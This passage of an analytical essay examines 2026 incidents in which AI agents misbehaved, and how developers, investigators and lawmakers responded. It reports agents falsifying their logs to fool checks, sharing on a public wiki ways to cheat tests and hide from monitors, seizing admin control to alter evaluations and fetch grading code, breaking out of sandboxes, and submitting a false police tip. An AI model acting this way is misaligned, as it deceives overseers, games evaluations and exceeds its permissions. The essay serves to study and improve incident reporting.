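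OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days on its premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, mostly using AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI itself. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics of the arrangement. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the University of Montreal, pointed out that METR needs the company's goodwill to get access again. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions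 in drafting the report, but it stood by its conclusions.

METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts to fool the check they imagined. This weakens the safeguard of comparing an agent's report with its logs, which otherwise looks easy and effective. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had at some point made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. The falsifications were small, and investigators found them, but a company that audits research by reading logs will need a copy that its agents cannot alter.

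OpenAI also partly explained the cause. During training, some agents had responded to broken tools by probing the systems around them, and training had sometimes rewarded the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of a similar idea, in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks where models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave as much. This begins to supply the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares say developers lack, though the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for. Anthropic doesn't think that cheating in training is the only cause.

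### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

The second incident began earlier than the first but became public later. Agents used DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to share ways to cheat on tests and hide from the people monitoring them. According to a timeline by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the agents began posting there on May 24, and on June 2 a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and they made backup copies when the moderator deleted pages. Their activity stopped on June 22, apart from a final burst in early July.

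Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that these agents were doing ordinary web-search tasks, not a security test. That makes it harder to blame their behaviour on tests that ask models to hack.

Nobody outside OpenAI connected the posts with the company until late August, when independent researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found them while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters published the story on September 4. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people familiar with the matter said that some investigators at the company wanted to look into such activity more widely, but others, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

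Mowshowitz thinks the company knew much earlier, before the attack on Hugging Face, because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses came to the wiki just before the activity stopped. If he is right, OpenAI stayed silent for more than ten weeks. During that time, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face attack, and Ryan says it refused to answer. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki. It described the incident as similar to ones it had already disclosed and said the industry has no standard for reporting such events.

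The story led OpenAI to disclose more. Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident within a day and promised a reporting framework within weeks. Later in September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Outsiders also learned where to look. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers quickly found more sites where agents had gathered. They could find these sites only because the agents had written on public pages.

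### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the page's form as if it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

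CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7. That was 81 days after the event and two days before Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions on real websites. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of giving up. Anthropic said the harm was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing its training. It also told every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

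The police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger that nobody had told them for months. Such a delay matters little when a single form is discarded, but it would have mattered a great deal if the tip had sent detectives after an innocent person.

| Incident | Began | First noticed by | Disclosed | By whom |
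|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Early July, after message-board activity from May 12 | OpenAI staff, late May | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| German wiki | May 24 | The wiki's moderator, by June 2 | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Police tip | July 18 | Anthropic | October 7 | Anthropic |

The Philadelphia incident was the only one that the developer disclosed before anyone else did. On the wiki and the police site, the first response to an AI agent's message was to treat it as spam. This was sensible, but it meant nobody there had a reason to ask who had sent the message.

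### What misconduct can reveal about research

Each of these incidents left a trace outside the company responsible. Hugging Face had its own security staff and good reason to report what happened, and the wiki was open to anyone. A skewed comparison in an internal experiment has no outside victim and leaves nothing on the public web. News of the wiki took more than two months to get out, so silent errors in research will probably take longer, and many will never become public.

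The "misconduct" resembles what research agents do when they rerun a useless method until it looks good, because the agents faced an impossible task and tried to get a passing score anyway. Between July 13 and July 19, OpenAI's agents then gained administrator control of a cluster that the company used for research. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A company whose agents can change its evaluations cannot fully trust the results, even if no agent set out to mislead it about its research.

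The incidents provide much less evidence about sabotage. These agents wrote openly about their plans and were numerous and noisy enough to crash a service, whereas a single agent could quietly weaken a safety experiment.

### What the incidents changed

The clearest effect was that one disclosure led to others. Anthropic says it searched for cases of Claude reaching outside systems because of OpenAI's announcement in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four known cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Meta also announced that its models had hacked real systems during testing. These companies might not have looked for such cases without the Hugging Face break-in.

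OpenAI attributes several changes in its work directly to the break-in. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored each kind of work separately. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on June 27 staff let the agents continue because they saw no need to stop them.

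OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. It cited both the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI separately delayed Astra's release because of the model's abilities, and said that Astra had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

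Anthropic also paused some work after the July disclosures, including security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Some of its other measures began before the disclosures. The effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy began in April. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair them. These earlier decisions are some of the best evidence that a developer will act on a private warning before anyone is hurt, at least when the delay is days or weeks.

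The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The statement dealt more directly with automated AI research than any other response. The attack probably helped it win signatures, but it did not commit any company to slowing down.

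The incidents also seem to have improved outsiders' access. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR argued afterwards that a proper investigation requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching training data. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays. Anthropic had worked with METR since before the summer, so the incidents can explain only part of the change.

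Governments' responses are harder to trace to a single cause, except for the legal actions, which could not exist without the break-in. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and in November, California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos models had already drawn official scrutiny for their hacking abilities before the break-in, so the government might have sought the accord even without the incidents.

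The same is true of the bills in Congress. Semafor reported that on September 3, the day before the wiki story appeared, two lawmakers introduced the first bill to pause AI development, and called the bill largely symbolic. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals that were more substantial, all public by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to come into force. Democrats won the House in November, and Ryan had promised hearings if they did.

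### Whether development slowed

Some AI research slowed for a few weeks. OpenAI says that its pause did not halt all research, and that some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed on hold. It released Astra on September 3, less than a month after announcing the delay. Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists the pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that neither company is stopping.

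Two weeks is about 4% of a year, which is small compared with the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. The incidents therefore changed how companies test and monitor their models much more than they changed the pace.

Astra also shows how a company can fix a known problem and become less able to see the next one. OpenAI used the break-in as the basis for a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in public products, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's. OpenAI now relies heavily on monitors that read that reasoning, and those monitors would have caught the July attack early.

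### When a harmless failure reassures people

Most failures do no serious damage, and people often take that as a sign of safety. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They gave students, NASA employees and contractors a story about a manager who cut corners on an unmanned space mission. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived by luck. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the loss, although the manager made the same decisions in all three versions.

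In another of their experiments, people controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was likely. They knew a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Among those who also knew that the rover had survived earlier storms, about three quarters drove on, compared with 13% of the rest. The two groups agreed on the odds, but the first group found them less worrying.

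The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a slower version of this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had first found damage to such seals in 1981, although the design allowed for none. After each case they analysed the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and cleared the next flight. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The people involved mostly followed the rules and believed what they said. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the weather was too cold for the seals, but managers found the engineers' data too weak to overturn a judgment that had held for years.

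The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe launches in a row would still happen about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert resembles the response to the early seal damage, because staff saw agents breaking the rules, judged the problem tolerable and carried on. Anthropic similarly admits that its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so models kept training on those tasks for longer than they should have. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that AI escape attempts and large-scale hacking were already public before July, and asks why people were not surprised until this incident.

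A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) suggests that a near miss makes people complacent if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, but more careful if they see it as one that almost did. The Hugging Face attack had a named victim and a detailed account of what the agents could reach. A false tip in a spam folder is easier to dismiss, even though the model behind it also did something it should not have. Research errors seldom come with a vivid account of how much worse they could have been, so people may get used to them especially easily.

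### How aviation learned from near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

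The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report errors and near misses in confidence. NASA runs it because many pilots did not trust the aviation regulator with their reports. Its staff remove names, look for patterns and send alerts. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports. Separately, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and airlines cannot set the terms of its investigations.

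The wiki incident resembles the United flight. One group of agents had improvised a message board, and OpenAI apparently shut them down. Outsiders heard nothing, while other agents at the company did something similar with worse results. If OpenAI had told other developers in June, Anthropic might have searched its transcripts a month earlier.

AI companies have weaker reasons to report near misses than pilots do. A pilot who reports one may be protecting their own life, while a company that publishes one gives evidence to rivals, regulators and people who want to sue it. Protection from penalties helps only if the law offers it, and it could also let a careless developer avoid blame. Aviation has also had decades to learn because airlines fly the same kinds of aircraft for many years, while AI companies replace their models within months.

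Still, a reporting system would work better for research errors than waiting for outsiders to find them. Staff could report a faulty comparison or a falsified log even if nobody had been hurt, and a neutral body could notice that several companies had the same problem.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models, defined by the computing power used to train them, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

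The definition of such an incident is narrow. Two of its four categories require a death or injury, caused either by unauthorised access to the model's weights or by the developer losing control of the model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

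None of the three incidents of 2026 clearly fits. Nobody was hurt. Some agents tried to hide what they were doing, but a developer could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

The European Union's AI Act is broader in some respects. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that range from two days for the gravest disruptions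 to 15 days for some other kinds of harm, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the EU rules better than the wiki does. Constantin notes that a wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly a security breach or serious harm. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about it, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. It is also less clear how the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, like the research model that led the attack.

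The rules cover automated AI research even less well. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Its category for deceptive models might cover a proven case of sabotage. But if a company discovered that it had based its latest model on a comparison an agent had unintentionally got wrong, neither law would normally require it to report the error.
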